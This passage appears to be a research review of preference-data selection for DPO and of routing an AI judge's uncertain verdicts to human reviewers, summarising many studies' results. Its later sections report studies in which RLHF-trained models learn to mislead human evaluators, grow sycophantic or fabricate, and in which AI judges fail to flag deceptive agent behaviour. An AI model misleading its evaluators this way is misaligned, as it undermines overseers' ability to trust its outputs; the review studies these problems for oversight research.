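The method offered some protection against collapse, in which a model learns to score well with the judge but loses its other abilities. In one run, a model with 2 billion parameters came to give only empty answers while its win rate rose above 70%. When Oh and colleagues trained the same model to be harmless with a weak reward model as the judge, its accuracy on standard tests fell by an average of 12 points under random selection and by less than half a point under active selection. But on a different dataset, a 3-billion-parameter model lost 9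 points under active selection and gained 1 under random selection. Each figure averages only three runs, so a single collapse can account for most of the difference.

### What close pairs do once they have labels

A different group of experiments starts with pairs that already have labels and asks which of them a model should learn from. Gao, Li and colleagues (2025), in *Principled Data Selection for Alignment*, found that it is often better to leave the hardest ones out. They measured difficulty by training models on half of the pairs and calculating the DPO loss on the other half. If Δ is the implicit reward of the preferred answer minus that of the rejected one, then

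loss = log(1 + exp(−Δ))

The loss is 0.05 when the model clearly agrees with the label (Δ = 3), 0.69 when it is undecided (Δ = 0), and 3.05 when it clearly disagrees (Δ = −3). By this measure, the hardest pairs are those on which the model clearly disagrees with the label, and those on which it is undecided fall in between.

Gao and colleagues' method, Selective DPO, trains only on the easier pairs, in order of difficulty. They kept the easiest half of UltraFeedback, a collection of about 61,000 pairs with AI ratings. They then tested the models on AlpacaEval 2, where an AI judge compares a model's answers to 805 questions with GPT-4-Turbo's. Win rates were 9 to 16 points higher than with ordinary DPO. Mistral-7B's, for example, was 28.9% instead of 12.5%.

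Part of the gain may come from longer answers, which AI judges tend to favour. Gao and colleagues acknowledge that their method produces longer answers. Their results still show a gain after a correction for length, but *Small-Margin Preferences Still Matter* (Pang, Zhu and colleagues, 2026) reports mixed results for the method with GPT-4.1 as the judge. With Llama-3-8B, the raw win rate on UltraFeedback rose from 16.8% to 30.4%, while the length-corrected rate fell slightly, from 9.4% to 8.9%. With Qwen-2.5-7B, the length-corrected rate rose slightly, from 2.4% to 3.1%.

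The hard pairs might do harm because their labels are wrong. To test this, Gao and colleagues reversed the labels of the hardest 40% of pairs in a smaller dataset, and the model got no better. They conclude that wrong labels are not the main problem. But reversing labels helps only if more than half of them are wrong. If 30% are wrong, reversing them all leaves 70% wrong. The test suggests that most of the labels are right, but a large minority could still be wrong and do considerable damage. Of the three hardest pairs they print, at least two look mislabelled to them. In one of these, the user asked for punctuation, and the preferred answer added a long description of the Alaskan coast.

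Other hard pairs differ greatly in quality. In one pair from the same dataset, near the point where training starts to do more harm than good, the user asks for the sum of two large numbers. The preferred answer is correct, and the rejected one is too small by a factor of about ten. A calculator would settle this immediately. The pair is hard only because a 7-billion-parameter model can't do the sum, and a larger model might learn something from it.

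That fits what Gao and colleagues found when they varied model size. Training worked best on 64% of the data for a model with 3 billion parameters, 71% for one with 7 billion and 81% for one with 14 billion. These results suggest that a pair can be too hard for one model and useful to another, but three model sizes on one small dataset aren't enough to establish a general rule.

Leaving out hard pairs can also weaken a model's skills. After training on the easiest half of UltraFeedback, Mistral-7B scored 14% on a test of school mathematics, compared with 30% after ordinary DPO. When Gao and colleagues kept 60% of the pairs, it scored 29%. Some of the drop came from correct answers in the wrong format, but they also attribute it to the missing mathematical examples.

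*Difficulty-Based Preference Data Selection by DPO Implicit Reward Gap* (Qi, Xu and Jin, 2025) recommends nearly the reverse. It ranks labelled pairs by Δ and keeps the lowest tenth. Gao and colleagues rank pairs by loss, which depends only on Δ and falls as Δ rises, so the two rankings are the same except that different models calculate them. Gao and colleagues discard the end that Qi and colleagues keep.

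Qi and colleagues justify their choice by the size of the update each pair causes. The update is proportional to 1/(1 + exp(Δ)), which is close to 0 when the model strongly agrees with the label and 1/2 when it favours neither response. Among pairs where the model agrees with the label, the closest should therefore teach it most. But the factor continues to rise towards 1 as the model's disagreement with the label grows, and the method selects the pairs with the lowest Δ, not those with Δ nearest zero. If the model disagrees with the label on more than a tenth of the pairs, the method selects only pairs where they disagree.

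The update's second factor measures how much a change in the model would alter Δ. It plays the same role as z in the information formula. It is small for two almost identical answers, so even a pair at exactly 50% may hardly change the model.

In the experiments, training on the selected tenth of the data worked about as well as training on all of it. On SHP, a collection of 385,000 human preferences, reward models scored 70.6% on a standard test after training on the selected tenth, 70.1% after training on everything and 68.8% after training on a random tenth. On Anthropic's human labels, the scores were 70.5%, 71.1% and 68.0%, in the same order. Reasoning was again weaker, however, and on one AI-labelled dataset, accuracy on reasoning questions was 61% with the selected tenth and 84% with all the data.

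Random selection did nearly as well as deliberate selection in these tests. When Qi and colleagues trained chatbots with DPO, a random tenth of UltraFeedback gave a length-corrected win rate of 17.5%, while the selected tenth and the full dataset each gave 18.4%. The selected pairs beat the random ones by about one point on each of the four datasets. With 805 questions, the standard error of a win rate in this range is about 1.3 points, so none of these gains means much alone, but their consistent direction is some evidence that selection helps.

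Pang and colleagues come closest to testing near-ties. They call a pair hard if an AI rater gave its two answers similar scores. They divided UltraFeedback into three groups by the size of this difference and trained a model with DPO on 5,000 pairs from each. Pairs with larger differences gave better results. Training on 2,000 pairs with identical scores made Llama-3-8B slightly worse and Mistral-7B slightly better on the length-corrected test, so the models seem to have learned very little from those pairs.

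Close pairs can do harm under DPO partly because DPO rewards only a growing gap between the probabilities of the two answers. Both probabilities can fall, as long as the rejected answer's falls faster. If the answers share most of their words, lowering the probability of one may also lower the probability of the other. This problem is called likelihood displacement.

Pang and colleagues therefore use DPO only on the easy pairs. Their method, MixDPO, then switches to supervised fine-tuning for the hard pairs, training the model to imitate the preferred answer. They counted about 7,400 pairs as hard because their scores differed by less than half a point. With Llama-3-8B, the length-corrected win rate on AlpacaEval 2 rose from 9.4% under ordinary DPO to 14.4%. On Arena-Hard, a test with more difficult questions, it fell from 20.4% to 16.6%. When they treated half of the dataset as hard, MixDPO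 did much worse than ordinary DPO, so the gain depends on choosing the threshold carefully.

Supervised fine-tuning doesn't use the rejected answer. If both answers are good, the model can learn from either, so the rater's preference makes little difference. MixDPO's results therefore suggest that close pairs contain useful answers, but they don't show that people should spend time deciding which answer in each pair is better. A simple test would be to fine-tune the model on a randomly chosen answer from each pair. If that worked as well as training on the preferred one, the company could use its near-ties for training without anyone reviewing them.

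### Why the results conflict

These studies all speak of hard or difficult pairs, but they mean different things by it:

| Study | What makes a pair hard | Source of the labels | Result |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gao and colleagues | A model trained on other pairs disagrees with the label, or barely agrees | AI ratings | Hard pairs do harm under DPO, but larger models can use more of them |
| Qi and colleagues | An already trained chatbot disagrees with the label, or barely agrees | People in some datasets, AI ratings in others | The hardest tenth does about as well as the full dataset |
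| Pang and colleagues | An AI rater gave both answers similar scores | AI ratings | Hard pairs do harm under DPO and can help under supervised fine-tuning |

The measures overlap only partly. Pang and colleagues report that the difference in ratings correlates with the DPO loss. But when Gao and colleagues sorted their pairs into easy, medium and difficult by loss, the differences in ratings looked similar in all three groups. A pair of sums, only one of which is right, can be hard by the first two measures and easy by the third. Two equally good answers about a treaty are hard by the third measure but may rank in the middle by the other two.

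The amount of data matters too. Qi and colleagues' method outperformed Selective DPO, but they gave each method only a tenth of the pairs. Gao and colleagues designed Selective DPO to keep about half, and had already found that keeping too few limits training to the simplest examples. The easiest tenth may well teach too little, while the hardest tenth contains useful corrections along with some errors, and the full dataset contains too many errors for a small model to handle. Both papers' findings would then be correct for what they measured.

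Neither paper shows how to reduce the number of human labels needed. To calculate Δ, a developer must know which answer the rater preferred, so someone or something must label all the pairs before selection starts. MixDPO has the same limitation because it needs ratings of both answers. These methods can save computing time or improve the trained model, but a company limited to 500 human reviews must choose its pairs before it has the labels. Only the work on active selection addresses that problem, and its results are mixed.

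Carefully labelled close pairs could settle much of this. A researcher could take pairs that a reward model scores nearly equally and have 17 people judge each one independently. If a clear majority prefers one answer, the reward model has probably missed a real difference. If the votes split evenly, the answers may be equally good or the raters may want different things, and their written reasons could help show which. The researcher could then train the same model separately on the clear-majority pairs, the evenly split pairs and randomly chosen pairs, using both DPO and supervised fine-tuning, and have people judge the results.

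The comparison would have to give each method the same number of votes. At seventeen votes per pair, the company's 500 reviews would cover only 29 pairs, while a single vote per pair would cover 500. Pairs with a clear majority might well teach more than random ones, but not enough to justify the extra votes needed to find them. If only those pairs helped, the company would need a way to recognize them that took fewer votes than relying on closeness, perhaps the disagreement of an ensemble. If random pairs did just as well for the same number of votes, there would be little reason to favour close calls in training.

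## Does sending an AI judge's unsure cases to people improve accuracy?

Confidence-based routing sends an AI judge's unsure cases to people, who may be able to correct its verdicts. This could help even if close calls are no more useful than other examples for training a model. In two large fact-checking experiments, routing was about 1.6 percentage points more accurate than the AI alone. On a broader range of tasks, it has improved accuracy little or not at all.

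### When to hand a case over

Routing is a form of selective prediction, in which a model answers the cases it is confident about and abstains from the rest. The model can become very accurate on the cases it answers, but the rest still need an answer, and whoever answers them may be no more accurate than the model.

Learning to defer takes that person's abilities into account. Mozannar and Sontag (2020), in *Consistent Estimators for Learning to Defer to an Expert*, train a classifier to predict the answer and a rejector to decide whether the classifier or a human expert should handle the case. The training data include the expert's past decisions, so the rejector can learn where the expert does well. In experiments in *Predict Responsibly* (Madras, Pitassi and Zemel, 2017), a model that learned to defer was more accurate than one that only learned to abstain, whatever share of cases they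 passed on.

If all errors are equally bad, the company should hand a case over when the person is more likely than the AI to be right about it. That depends on the person's accuracy as well as the AI's doubt. If the AI judge is 55% sure which of two proofs is sound, a reviewer who can only guess will do slightly worse. But if the judge is 85% sure which of two answers correctly describes a town's bus routes, and a reviewer who has lived there for years would be right 95% of the time, the case should go to the reviewer. *Calibrated Learning to Defer with One-vs-All Classifiers* (2022) points out that an expert with extra knowledge may outperform even the best possible classifier.

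A fixed threshold works well in one simple situation. If the judge is calibrated and reviewers are right 75% of the time on every kind of case, the company should keep verdicts above 75% confidence and send people the rest. But reviewers usually find some cases harder than others, and often the same ones as the AI. Shi and colleagues give a formula that covers any routing rule:

change in accuracy = share of cases routed where the person is right and the AI wrong − share of cases routed where the person is wrong and the AI right

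Cases that both get right, or both get wrong, use up human time without changing the result.

### A test on 1,918 sentences

Jain and colleagues at Google DeepMind tested routing on 1,918 sentences from answers that Google's chatbot gave real users in late 2023 and early 2024. A typical sentence might say that phosphorus and nitrogen act as fertilizers for algae. The task was to decide whether each sentence was accurate, and the researchers treated the majority verdict of three specially trained raters as the correct answer.

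The AI judge was a version of Gemini 1.5 Pro trained for fact-checking. It split a sentence into separate claims, searched the web, selected quotations, reasoned about each claim and gave an overall verdict. The researchers ran it 50 times on every sentence, discarded outputs with formatting errors, and took the most common verdict. Its confidence was the share of the remaining runs that agreed with that verdict, and this measure was fairly well calibrated.

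The human raters were 475 online workers not selected for fact-checking skill. They could search the web, and each sentence received 5.5 ratings on average. Individual ratings were right 75.1% of the time, and the majority verdict 80.6%. The AI was right 87.7% of the time, so replacing it entirely with the human majority verdict would have lowered accuracy by about seven points.

The AI's confidence was 62% or lower on 280 sentences, about 15% of the total. On these, it was right only 60.5% of the time, against 71.3% for the human majority. Using the human verdicts for these sentences and the AI's for the rest raised accuracy to 89.3%. The gain follows directly from the numbers:

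280 × (0.713 − 0.605) / 1,918 ≈ 0.016, or 1.6 percentage points

That is a net gain of about 30 correct verdicts. If the researchers had handed over 280 sentences at random, they could have expected a net loss of about 20, because people were less accurate than the AI overall. So the AI's confidence was a useful guide to where people could help.

The gain took a lot of rating time, though. The 280 sentences took about 1,540 ratings. At the raters' average pace of 25 an hour, that is roughly 61 hours of work, or two hours for each extra correct verdict. A single rating per sentence would have been more efficient. In a later wave of the study, individual raters without help were right on 67.3% of ratings for these sentences. At that accuracy, one rating per sentence would give about 19 extra correct verdicts for 11 hours of work, or 35 minutes each.

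The possible gain was also limited. Only about 111 of the AI's roughly 236 errors were among the 280 sentences, so even perfect reviewers could not have raised overall accuracy above about 93.5%.

The 1.6-point figure may be slightly inflated, because Jain and colleagues chose the 62% threshold using the same sentences on which they measured the result. But a range of thresholds below 74% also beat the AI alone, so the finding doesn't depend on choosing exactly 62%.

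Every sentence in this test had a right answer, so when the AI was unsure, better research could in principle have found it. The result is therefore good evidence for sending people cases that the AI judge doesn't know how to decide, but it doesn't support sending them true near-ties, which may have no right answer.

### Help that makes reviewers worse

The AI had already researched the doubtful sentences, so its work might have helped the people who took them over. It might also have misled them, because it was less accurate on these sentences than they were. To find out, Jain and colleagues divided raters into ten groups of about 72 people. One group worked without help, and each of the others saw a different part of the AI's output.

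Three of the groups show the main pattern. The figures are the accuracy of individual ratings on the 280 sentences:

| What raters saw | When the AI was right | When the AI was wrong | Overall |
|---|---|---|---|
| Nothing from the AI | 71.3% | 61.5% | 67.3% |
| Search results and selected quotations | 79.3% | 64.0% | 73.3% |
| The same, plus the AI's reasoning and verdicts | 86% | about 45% | 69.8% |

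(The 45% is worked out from the other figures in its row and the AI's accuracy of 60.5%.)

Raters who saw the AI's reasoning and verdicts did very well when the AI was right and worse than chance when it was wrong. This is over-reliance, where people follow AI mistakes they would have avoided on their own. Showing the verdict and a confidence score without the reasoning also caused over-reliance. Showing only search results and quotations helped raters when the AI was right and did not hurt them when it was wrong. This was the only form of help that significantly raised overall accuracy.

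Even a sensible person who gives any weight to an AI's advice will sometimes follow its mistakes, but the advice is still useful if it helps more than it hurts. Here the verdicts raised overall accuracy slightly, from 67.3% to 69.8%, though the difference could be chance. The stronger objection to showing the verdicts is that people did better with the quotations alone.

The best form of help may depend on which cases people receive. If the rates in the table also held for easier sentences, raters would do better with the verdicts than with quotations alone once the AI was right more than about 74% of the time. Above about 76%, however, the AI would be more accurate than raters who saw its verdicts, so there would be no reason to ask them. If the routing works well, there is therefore hardly any range of AI accuracy in which showing the verdict is best.

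Two other ideas did not help. One group saw two complete arguments, one for each verdict, as in a one-turn debate. Its accuracy was 64.9%, no better than without help, perhaps because the text was very long and the model had no training in arguing both sides. The researchers also offered some raters a bonus, equal to their hourly pay, for getting at least 80% right. The bonus didn't significantly raise overall accuracy, and raters who saw the AI's reasoning and verdicts still over-relied on them.

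In a further round, several raters judged each sentence with the help of search results and quotations. Their majority verdicts were right on 84.5% of the doubtful sentences, which brought overall accuracy to 91.3%. The quotations may not account for the whole two-point improvement over routing without help, because the comparison used unassisted ratings from the first wave, and some of the raters in the new round had practised since then.

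A third wave, with about 470 people in each group, suggests that practice mattered a lot. People working without help now judged 82.7% of the full set of sentences correctly, up from 75.1%. Routing with unassisted majority verdicts reached 90.3% accuracy, a larger gain from routing than before. Adding search results and quotations raised this only to 90.5%. Showing people the AI's full output, including its confidence, now lowered their individual accuracy on the doubtful sentences from 74.1% to 70.0%.

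Shi and colleagues found a similar danger on a wider range of tasks. In one condition, raters saw a model's three most likely answers, each with a short reason, in random order and without confidence scores, to discourage them from simply following the model. On questions that the AI judge, a Claude Sonnet model, had got wrong, majorities of three raters were right 20.6% of the time with this help and 36.7% without it. When the model's first choice was wrong but another of its answers was right, raters seldom picked the right one, doing so only 11% and 16% of the time in two of the datasets. Shi and colleagues did not establish that raters were assigned to conditions at random, so part of the difference may come from the raters themselves. Still, hiding which answer the AI prefers doesn't seem to be enough to keep people's judgment independent.

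### When people don't follow the AI enough

In *Designing Human-AI Collaboration*, Agarwal, Moehring and Wolitzky (2025) found the opposite problem. They asked members of the public to judge statements based on Wikipedia, about 65% of which were true. GPT-4o gave a probability that each statement was true, which the researchers then calibrated. The model had no web access, but participants had a link to a Google search. They earned 35 cents for each correct answer, and their chance of winning an additional $20 rose with the accuracy of their stated probabilities.

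The first stage measured how accurate people were at each level of AI confidence. Its 1,501 participants each judged 30 statements and always saw the AI's probability. When the AI was undecided, at 50%, people were right 62% of the time. Their advantage disappeared as the AI became more certain, and below 33% or above 69% they did worse than if they had followed the AI.

The best policy was therefore to accept the AI's verdict outside that range and give people the cases inside it. In the second stage, 2,000 new participants judged 40 statements each, eight under each of five policies. The table leaves out a policy that showed people a simplified version of the AI's prediction, and adds the AI alone for comparison:

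| Policy | Accuracy | Human time per statement |
|---|---|---|
| People judge everything, without the AI's prediction | 68.9% | 48 seconds |
| People judge everything, with the prediction | 72.3% | 45 seconds |
| The AI judges everything | 73.3% | None |
| People judge the uncertain cases, without the prediction | 74.7% | 16 seconds |
| People judge the uncertain cases, with the prediction | 74.9% | 20 seconds |

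The times are averages over all statements, including those that no person saw. Routing was more accurate than having people judge everything with the AI's help, and it took less than half the time. Showing people the prediction on uncertain cases made no clear difference, which makes sense because a probability near 50% gives them very little information.

With these participants and this AI, a more elaborate way of combining their judgments would hardly have improved on simple routing. Agarwal and colleagues fitted a statistical model that used both the AI's probability and the participant's to make the best possible decision on every statement. Its accuracy was 75.3%, only 0.4 percentage points above simple routing.

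Oddly, people who had both the AI's prediction and a search engine did worse than the AI alone. For one group of statements, participants learned that each had a 24% chance of being true. Calling them all false would have been right 76% of the time, but participants' accuracy was 73%. For another group, with an 81% chance of being true, their accuracy was 78%.

People might do this because they distrust the AI or because they trust their own research too much. To separate the two explanations, Agarwal and colleagues first estimated how informative people's own research was, using answers from people who had not seen a prediction. They then estimated how much weight people gave to their research and to the AI when they had both. People gave the AI nearly the right weight but greatly overrated their own findings. When participants were certain a statement was false, it was true 29% of the time.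 In the researchers' model, correcting this overconfidence would raise accuracy by 1.7 points, while correcting the weight on the AI would add only 0.1.

Professionals may behave differently. In an earlier study by Agarwal and colleagues, radiologists judged their own information well but gave too little weight to the AI. So a company whose reviewers ignore a good AI judge should find out why before it tries to fix the problem. If reviewers already believe the judge is accurate but overrate themselves, telling them how accurate it is may do little.

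Participants also spent about 40% less time on a statement when the AI was certain than when it was undecided. Agarwal and colleagues estimate that the drop in effort did little harm to accuracy, but it is another reason not to pay people to review cases where they will mostly defer to the AI.

The two experiments can be reconciled, because the same person could easily give too little weight to a reliable probability and too much to a persuasive explanation. Agarwal and colleagues showed participants only a number, and the serious mistakes came on confident cases, where participants should have given the number more weight. Jain and colleagues showed raters a detailed argument and studied only doubtful cases, where the AI was often wrong.

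People may also count the same evidence twice. *A Bayesian Framework for Human-AI Collaboration* (Amin, Bennouna and colleagues, 2026) models people who treat the AI's advice as independent of what they already know, even when both rest on the same evidence. Suppose a rater and an AI are each right 70% of the time on true-or-false questions. If their errors are independent and they agree, they are right about 84% of the time. But if both relied on the same web page, their agreement adds no information, and the chance that they are right is still 70%. A rater who doesn't notice this will be too confident when the AI agrees.

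### The two conditions for success

Jain and colleagues say routing worked in their experiment because the AI's confidence was a usable guide to its accuracy and because people's errors were different enough from the AI's. The accuracy figures reflect both conditions. On the 1,638 sentences where the AI was confident, it was about 92% accurate and the human majority was about 82% accurate. On the 280 where it was not confident, the AI's accuracy fell to 60.5%, while the human majority's fell only to 71.3%.

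The second condition is easy to overlook. If human accuracy had fallen as steeply as the AI's, people would have been right on only about 50% of the doubtful sentences. Routing would then have lowered overall accuracy by about 1.5 points instead of raising it by 1.6, even though the AI's confidence would have been just as well calibrated.

Shi and colleagues show that it isn't enough for people and AI to make different errors, either. They collected human and AI judgments on 3,957 items from eight datasets, covering tasks such as checking facts, spotting deception and recognizing unsafe plans. Majorities of three people were right 62.5% of the time and Claude Sonnet 65.3%. The majority was right and Sonnet wrong on 12.7% of items, and the reverse on 15.5%. A perfect router, which would pick the right answer whenever either side had it, would have scored 78%.

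Real routers fell far short of that. The researchers tried 260 combinations of dataset, confidence measure, calibration method, and human and AI source. Even when they picked the best routing rule for each combination after seeing the test results, accuracy averaged 0.3 points below that of the better source alone. This is a demanding comparison, because a company with a new kind of task may not know in advance whether its people or its AI will do better. But a method that needs human ratings should at least beat the better of its two sources. *Toward Human-AI Complementarity Across Diverse Tasks* (Xu, Dahmani and colleagues, 2026) reported a gain of only 0.4 points over the AI alone on an earlier mix of tasks.

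In Shi and colleagues' study, Sonnet's stated confidence was usually higher for right verdicts than for wrong ones (AUROC 0.73). But a router has to find the cases where the AI is wrong and the person is right, and a score that identifies hard questions will also pick out many that both get wrong. People's own certainty, measured by agreement among raters, was a weaker guide (AUROC 0.64). Recalibrating the confidence scores didn't necessarily make wrong verdicts easier to identify.

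Learning to defer should in principle solve this, since it predicts the person's accuracy as well as the AI's. Shi and colleagues tried several versions. One used the person's and the AI's confidence to predict whether each was right. Another, tested with a small open model, learned from past results to predict from the question alone which of the two to trust. Neither gave consistent gains. A shortage of training data may be part of the reason, but a company with a few hundred past reviews would have even less.

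A company can test both conditions before it adopts routing, but the test takes many reviews. It would need people's verdicts on a sample of doubtful and confident cases, and more reliable answers to compare them with. With 100 doubtful cases, the measured difference between human and AI accuracy would have a standard error of about 7 points, so an 11-point advantage like the one Jain and colleagues found could easily be due to chance. With 280 doubtful cases, the standard error would fall to about 4 points, but reviewing each case once would use more than half of the company's 500 reviews. The company would also have to repeat the test after replacing its judge or once its reviewers had gained much experience, because either change can shift the confidence level below which people do better than the AI.

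## What errors does this rule miss, and how can random checks find them?

Confidence-based routing leaves the judge's confident verdicts unchecked, so the mistakes among them remain. Suppose the company's AI judge is unsure about 1,000 of its 10,000 verdicts and gets 40% of those wrong. It is confident about the other 9,000 and gets 2% of those wrong. That makes 400 errors among the unsure verdicts and 180 among the confident ones.

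Reviewers who can recognize errors would find about 200 by checking 500 unsure verdicts, but only about 10 by checking 500 confident ones. The company should therefore review the unsure verdicts unless an error in a confident verdict does more than 20 times as much harm.

Some confident errors may well do that much harm, especially if most of the unsure verdicts are near-ties. The factor of 20 also assumes that 2% of the confident verdicts are wrong, which the company doesn't know. If 10% were wrong, the confident verdicts would contain 900 errors, and the factor would fall to 4. Reviews of the unsure verdicts would look the same in both cases, so the company can't use them to find out how many confident verdicts are wrong.

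### Why a judge can be sure and wrong

Asking an AI judge the same question many times exposes mistakes that vary from one attempt to the next, but not mistakes that the judge makes every time. If it has wrongly learned that a drug is safe in pregnancy, it may give the same wrong verdict 20 times out of 20, for a measured confidence of 100%. Asking a second judge won't help if both learned the error from the same websites. Human reviewers who read those websites may also make the same mistake.

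Judges also make confident errors on unfamiliar cases. A judge trained on data up to 2025 may be sure that an answer naming a certain minister is right, although the minister left office in 2026. *Robust Sampling for Active Statistical Inference* (Li, Zrnic and Candès, 2025) names such differences between training data and new cases as a reason confidence scores go wrong.

Confident errors also become more common when a developer selects the answers a judge rates highest. Suppose one in 100 of a chatbot's answers is wrong in a way that the judge rates above any right answer. If the chatbot writes one answer per question, 1% of its answers have this flaw. If it writes 50 and the developer keeps the one rated highest, there is about a 40% chance that at least one has the flaw and a flawed answer is selected, even though the judge is no worse than before.

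Training against a reward model, known as reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF), can have a similar effect. *How RLHF Amplifies Sycophancy* (2026) proves that sycophancy, such as agreeing with a user's false claim, increases when sycophantic answers are overrepresented among the original model's highest-scoring answers.

### Answers that win approval without being right

*Language Models Learn to Mislead Humans via RLHF* (Wen, Zhong and colleagues, 2024) tested whether such training also misleads people. In one task, a model chose between two answers to a question about a long text and argued for its choice, and 35 experienced readers had three minutes to decide which answer was right. In the other, a model wrote a program, and 10 engineering and computer science students had ten minutes to test it. Both groups judged outputs from before and after RLHF without knowing which were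 which.

The reading task used two reward models, one trained on judgments of similar arguments and one on general chatbot preferences. The false positive rate is the share of wrong outputs that evaluators accepted as right:

| Task | Rise in human approval | False positive rate before RLHF | After RLHF |
|---|---|---|---|
| Reading, task-specific reward model | 6.0 points | 41.0% | 65.1% |
| Reading, general reward model | 9.4 points | 46.7% | 70.2% |
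| Programming | 14.3 points | 29.6% | 47.9% |

The share of outputs that were correct hardly changed. In the reading task, evaluators also accepted more wrong answers with 100% confidence. A company that looked for errors only among the cases its evaluators doubted would therefore have missed more errors after RLHF than before. Evaluators spent slightly longer on the programs written after RLHF, so less effort doesn't explain the result.

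These figures probably overstate what ordinary training does. In *Is the evidence in 'Language Models Learn to Mislead Humans via RLHF' valid?*, Chandna, Fluri and Carroll examined the experiment's code and found that the reward models in the reading task never saw the text that the questions were about. The model being trained saw only a short piece of it, which in about 87% of cases did not contain enough information to answer the question. The model could therefore hardly learn to answer correctly, and could raise its score only by making its answers sound correct.

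When Chandna and colleagues supplied the full texts and used a newer model that reasoned before answering, accuracy rose from 49% to 72% during training. They reran only one of the three set-ups and did not repeat the tests with people. They also accept that training on human approval can create an incentive to mislead.

The experiment is therefore weak evidence about training in which the reward depends on whether an answer is right. But it may be a fair model of tasks nobody can check properly. A reward model that has never seen the text is in much the same position as a reader who can't follow the algebra in a proof. Wen and colleagues' results are consistent with this distinction, because a model they trained on true correctness misled evaluators far less often when it was wrong.

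Later studies have found related effects. *Machine Bullshit* (2025) compared two Llama models before and after RLHF and reports that the training made their answers more indifferent to the truth. *Understanding and Reducing Misalignment in Persuasion Optimization* (2026) rewarded models only for changing people's beliefs, and misaligned behaviour, including fabrication, increased substantially. This doesn't seem inevitable, since a better starting model, explicit guidance on strategy and a reward that accounted for honesty could together make models both more persuasive and better behaved.

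### When confidence says nothing about error

A simpler reason routing can miss errors is that the judge's confidence may be unrelated to whether it is right. Xu and colleagues found this on the tasks that matter most for safety. They assembled 1,886 items from nine sources to test knowledge, fact-finding, long-text reading and detection of deceptive AI behaviour. They left one source out of the routing experiment because the AI judge, GPT-5-mini, was right on 98.3% of its test items.

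Of the remaining 1,586 items, 634 were used to calibrate confidence and choose thresholds, and 952 to test the result. GPT-5-mini answered each item 20 times. Its verdict was the most common answer, and its confidence was the average confidence it stated when giving that answer. At least three people recruited online also answered each item.

GPT-5-mini was right on 68.9% of the test items and the human majority on 49.9%. The best routing rules reached 69.3%, a gain of about four items out of 952. The study had about a 5% chance of detecting an effect that small, so the result is compatible with routing having no effect.

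The potential gain was also small, because the AI was wrong and the human majority right on only 8.9% of items. Even a perfect router would have scored about 78%. The actual routers achieved less than a twentieth of that gain, since the AI's confidence did not identify the items that the human majority would have corrected.

Deception detection was the worst case. Raters and the AI read 306 conversations and records of AI agents at work and decided whether the assistant's behaviour was suspicious. GPT-5-mini was right on 76.8% of them, but its confidence was only about as good as chance at separating its right answers from its wrong ones (AUROC about 0.5). Xu and colleagues tried 39 ways of measuring or recalibrating confidence, and none did noticeably better. On one of the three deception datasets, GPT-5-mini was wrong about 40% of the time while its confidence remained high.

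Recalibration can't help when confidence is unrelated to accuracy, because rescaling the scores leaves the verdicts in the same order. If this were true of the company's 10,000 verdicts, the 500 least confident would contain about as many errors as any other 500.

Confidence looked much more useful on a set of 191 items that Xu and colleagues selected because the AI was least sure of them, with an AUROC of 0.81. Some of that may come from differences between the datasets in the set. Among the items held out for testing, GPT-5-mini got none of 11 very hard exam questions right, but six of seven items from one of the deception datasets. A score that was simply lower for all exam questions would do well on such a mixture without helping anyone decide which exam question to review.

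People did no better than the AI on these unsure items. On the 122 kept for testing, the AI was right 37.7% of the time, the human majority 35.2% and individual people 28.4%. A perfect router would have scored 53.3%, because people got some items right that the AI got wrong. A simple threshold rule scored 40.2%, and a rule that also compared the AI's confidence with people's scored 41.8%. With majority verdicts, neither gain was statistically significant.

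Seeing GPT-5-mini's two most likely answers made individual raters more accurate, but not much better at finding its errors. With this help, they were right 38.3% of the time. Their accuracy rose by 17.4 points when the AI was right and by a statistically insignificant 5.3 points when it was wrong.

In another condition, GPT-5-mini divided each item into smaller questions and asked people about those it was unsure of. This helped with some tasks but failed on deception, where the smaller questions were about the content of a conversation, such as gardening advice, and not about whether the assistant was behaving suspiciously. If people see only what an AI is unsure about, they can't correct it when it overlooks something it should have questioned.

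All the raters were members of the public, and many questions required advanced science, so experts might have produced a very different result. The study also used only one AI judge, a model well behind today's strongest. Some of the public test questions may have been in the judge's training data. Raters could also consult other AI tools, which may have made their mistakes more like the judge's.

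A company can't tell from a judge's accuracy how well the judge's confidence predicts its errors. In *READY or Not*, Chatrath, Zhu and colleagues (2026) evaluated 16 AI systems on 750 questions about patient records. Without human review, GPT-5.4 was right on 72.8% of cases and Sonnet 5 on 72.5%. To meet a reliability target of 76%, however, GPT-5.4 needed human review of 39.2% of cases and Sonnet 5 needed it for 29.6%. They chose each system's review policy on one set of cases and tested it on others, which guards against choosing a threshold that worked only by luck.

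### Reviewers who already believe the verdict

The company could have people review some of the confident verdicts, but reviewers who expect the judge to be right may confirm its mistakes. In *Confirmation bias*, Recchia, Mangat and colleagues (2025) tested this in two studies, telling participants that the AI was usually but not always right.

In the first study, 192 people each answered four two-choice questions about law, medicine and the grammar of Lojban, an invented language. They guessed, questioned GPT-3.5, and then answered again. When asked directly beforehand, GPT-3.5 had answered exactly three of each person's four questions correctly.

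People's accuracy rose from about 55% to 71%, still significantly below the 75% they would have scored by copying GPT-3.5's original answers. The probability they gave to those answers rose from 53% to 81%. People got 72 (about 38%) of the 192 questions that GPT-3.5 had got wrong right. In 20 of those 72, GPT-3.5 had switched to the right answer during the conversation, so the person didn't have to overrule it.

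Half of the participants first read GPT-3.5's arguments for both answers. They did better than the others when GPT-3.5's original answer was wrong, but not significantly better overall.

More time and better sources might not have helped these people. In the second study, 106 freelancers each answered 48 questions on similar subjects. For each question, they read an answer from GPT-4, which was right 75% of the time, and then researched the question online for about 20 minutes. Half of them also received GPT-4's suggestions about what to check. Average accuracy was 73% with the suggestions and 74% without them, so neither group did better than if it had accepted every one of GPT-4's answers.

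The research made people more confident in GPT-4's answer even when it was wrong, though their confidence rose more when it was right. The same was true of a second group, who earned a $15 bonus for most of the questions they got right. Recchia and colleagues suggest that people may have become more confident whenever they found support for any of GPT-4's claims, even if the claim did not settle the question. A wrong answer usually contains many true statements, so a reviewer who checks them one by one can easily end up reassured.

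Ten other people did the research without seeing any AI answer and were also right 73% of the time, but the group is too small for a firm comparison, with individual scores ranging from 50% to 90%. Average accuracy also doesn't measure how well a reviewer finds the AI's errors. Someone who copied GPT-4 every time would be right on 75% of questions and find none of its errors, while someone who was right on 73% for independent reasons would find most of them.

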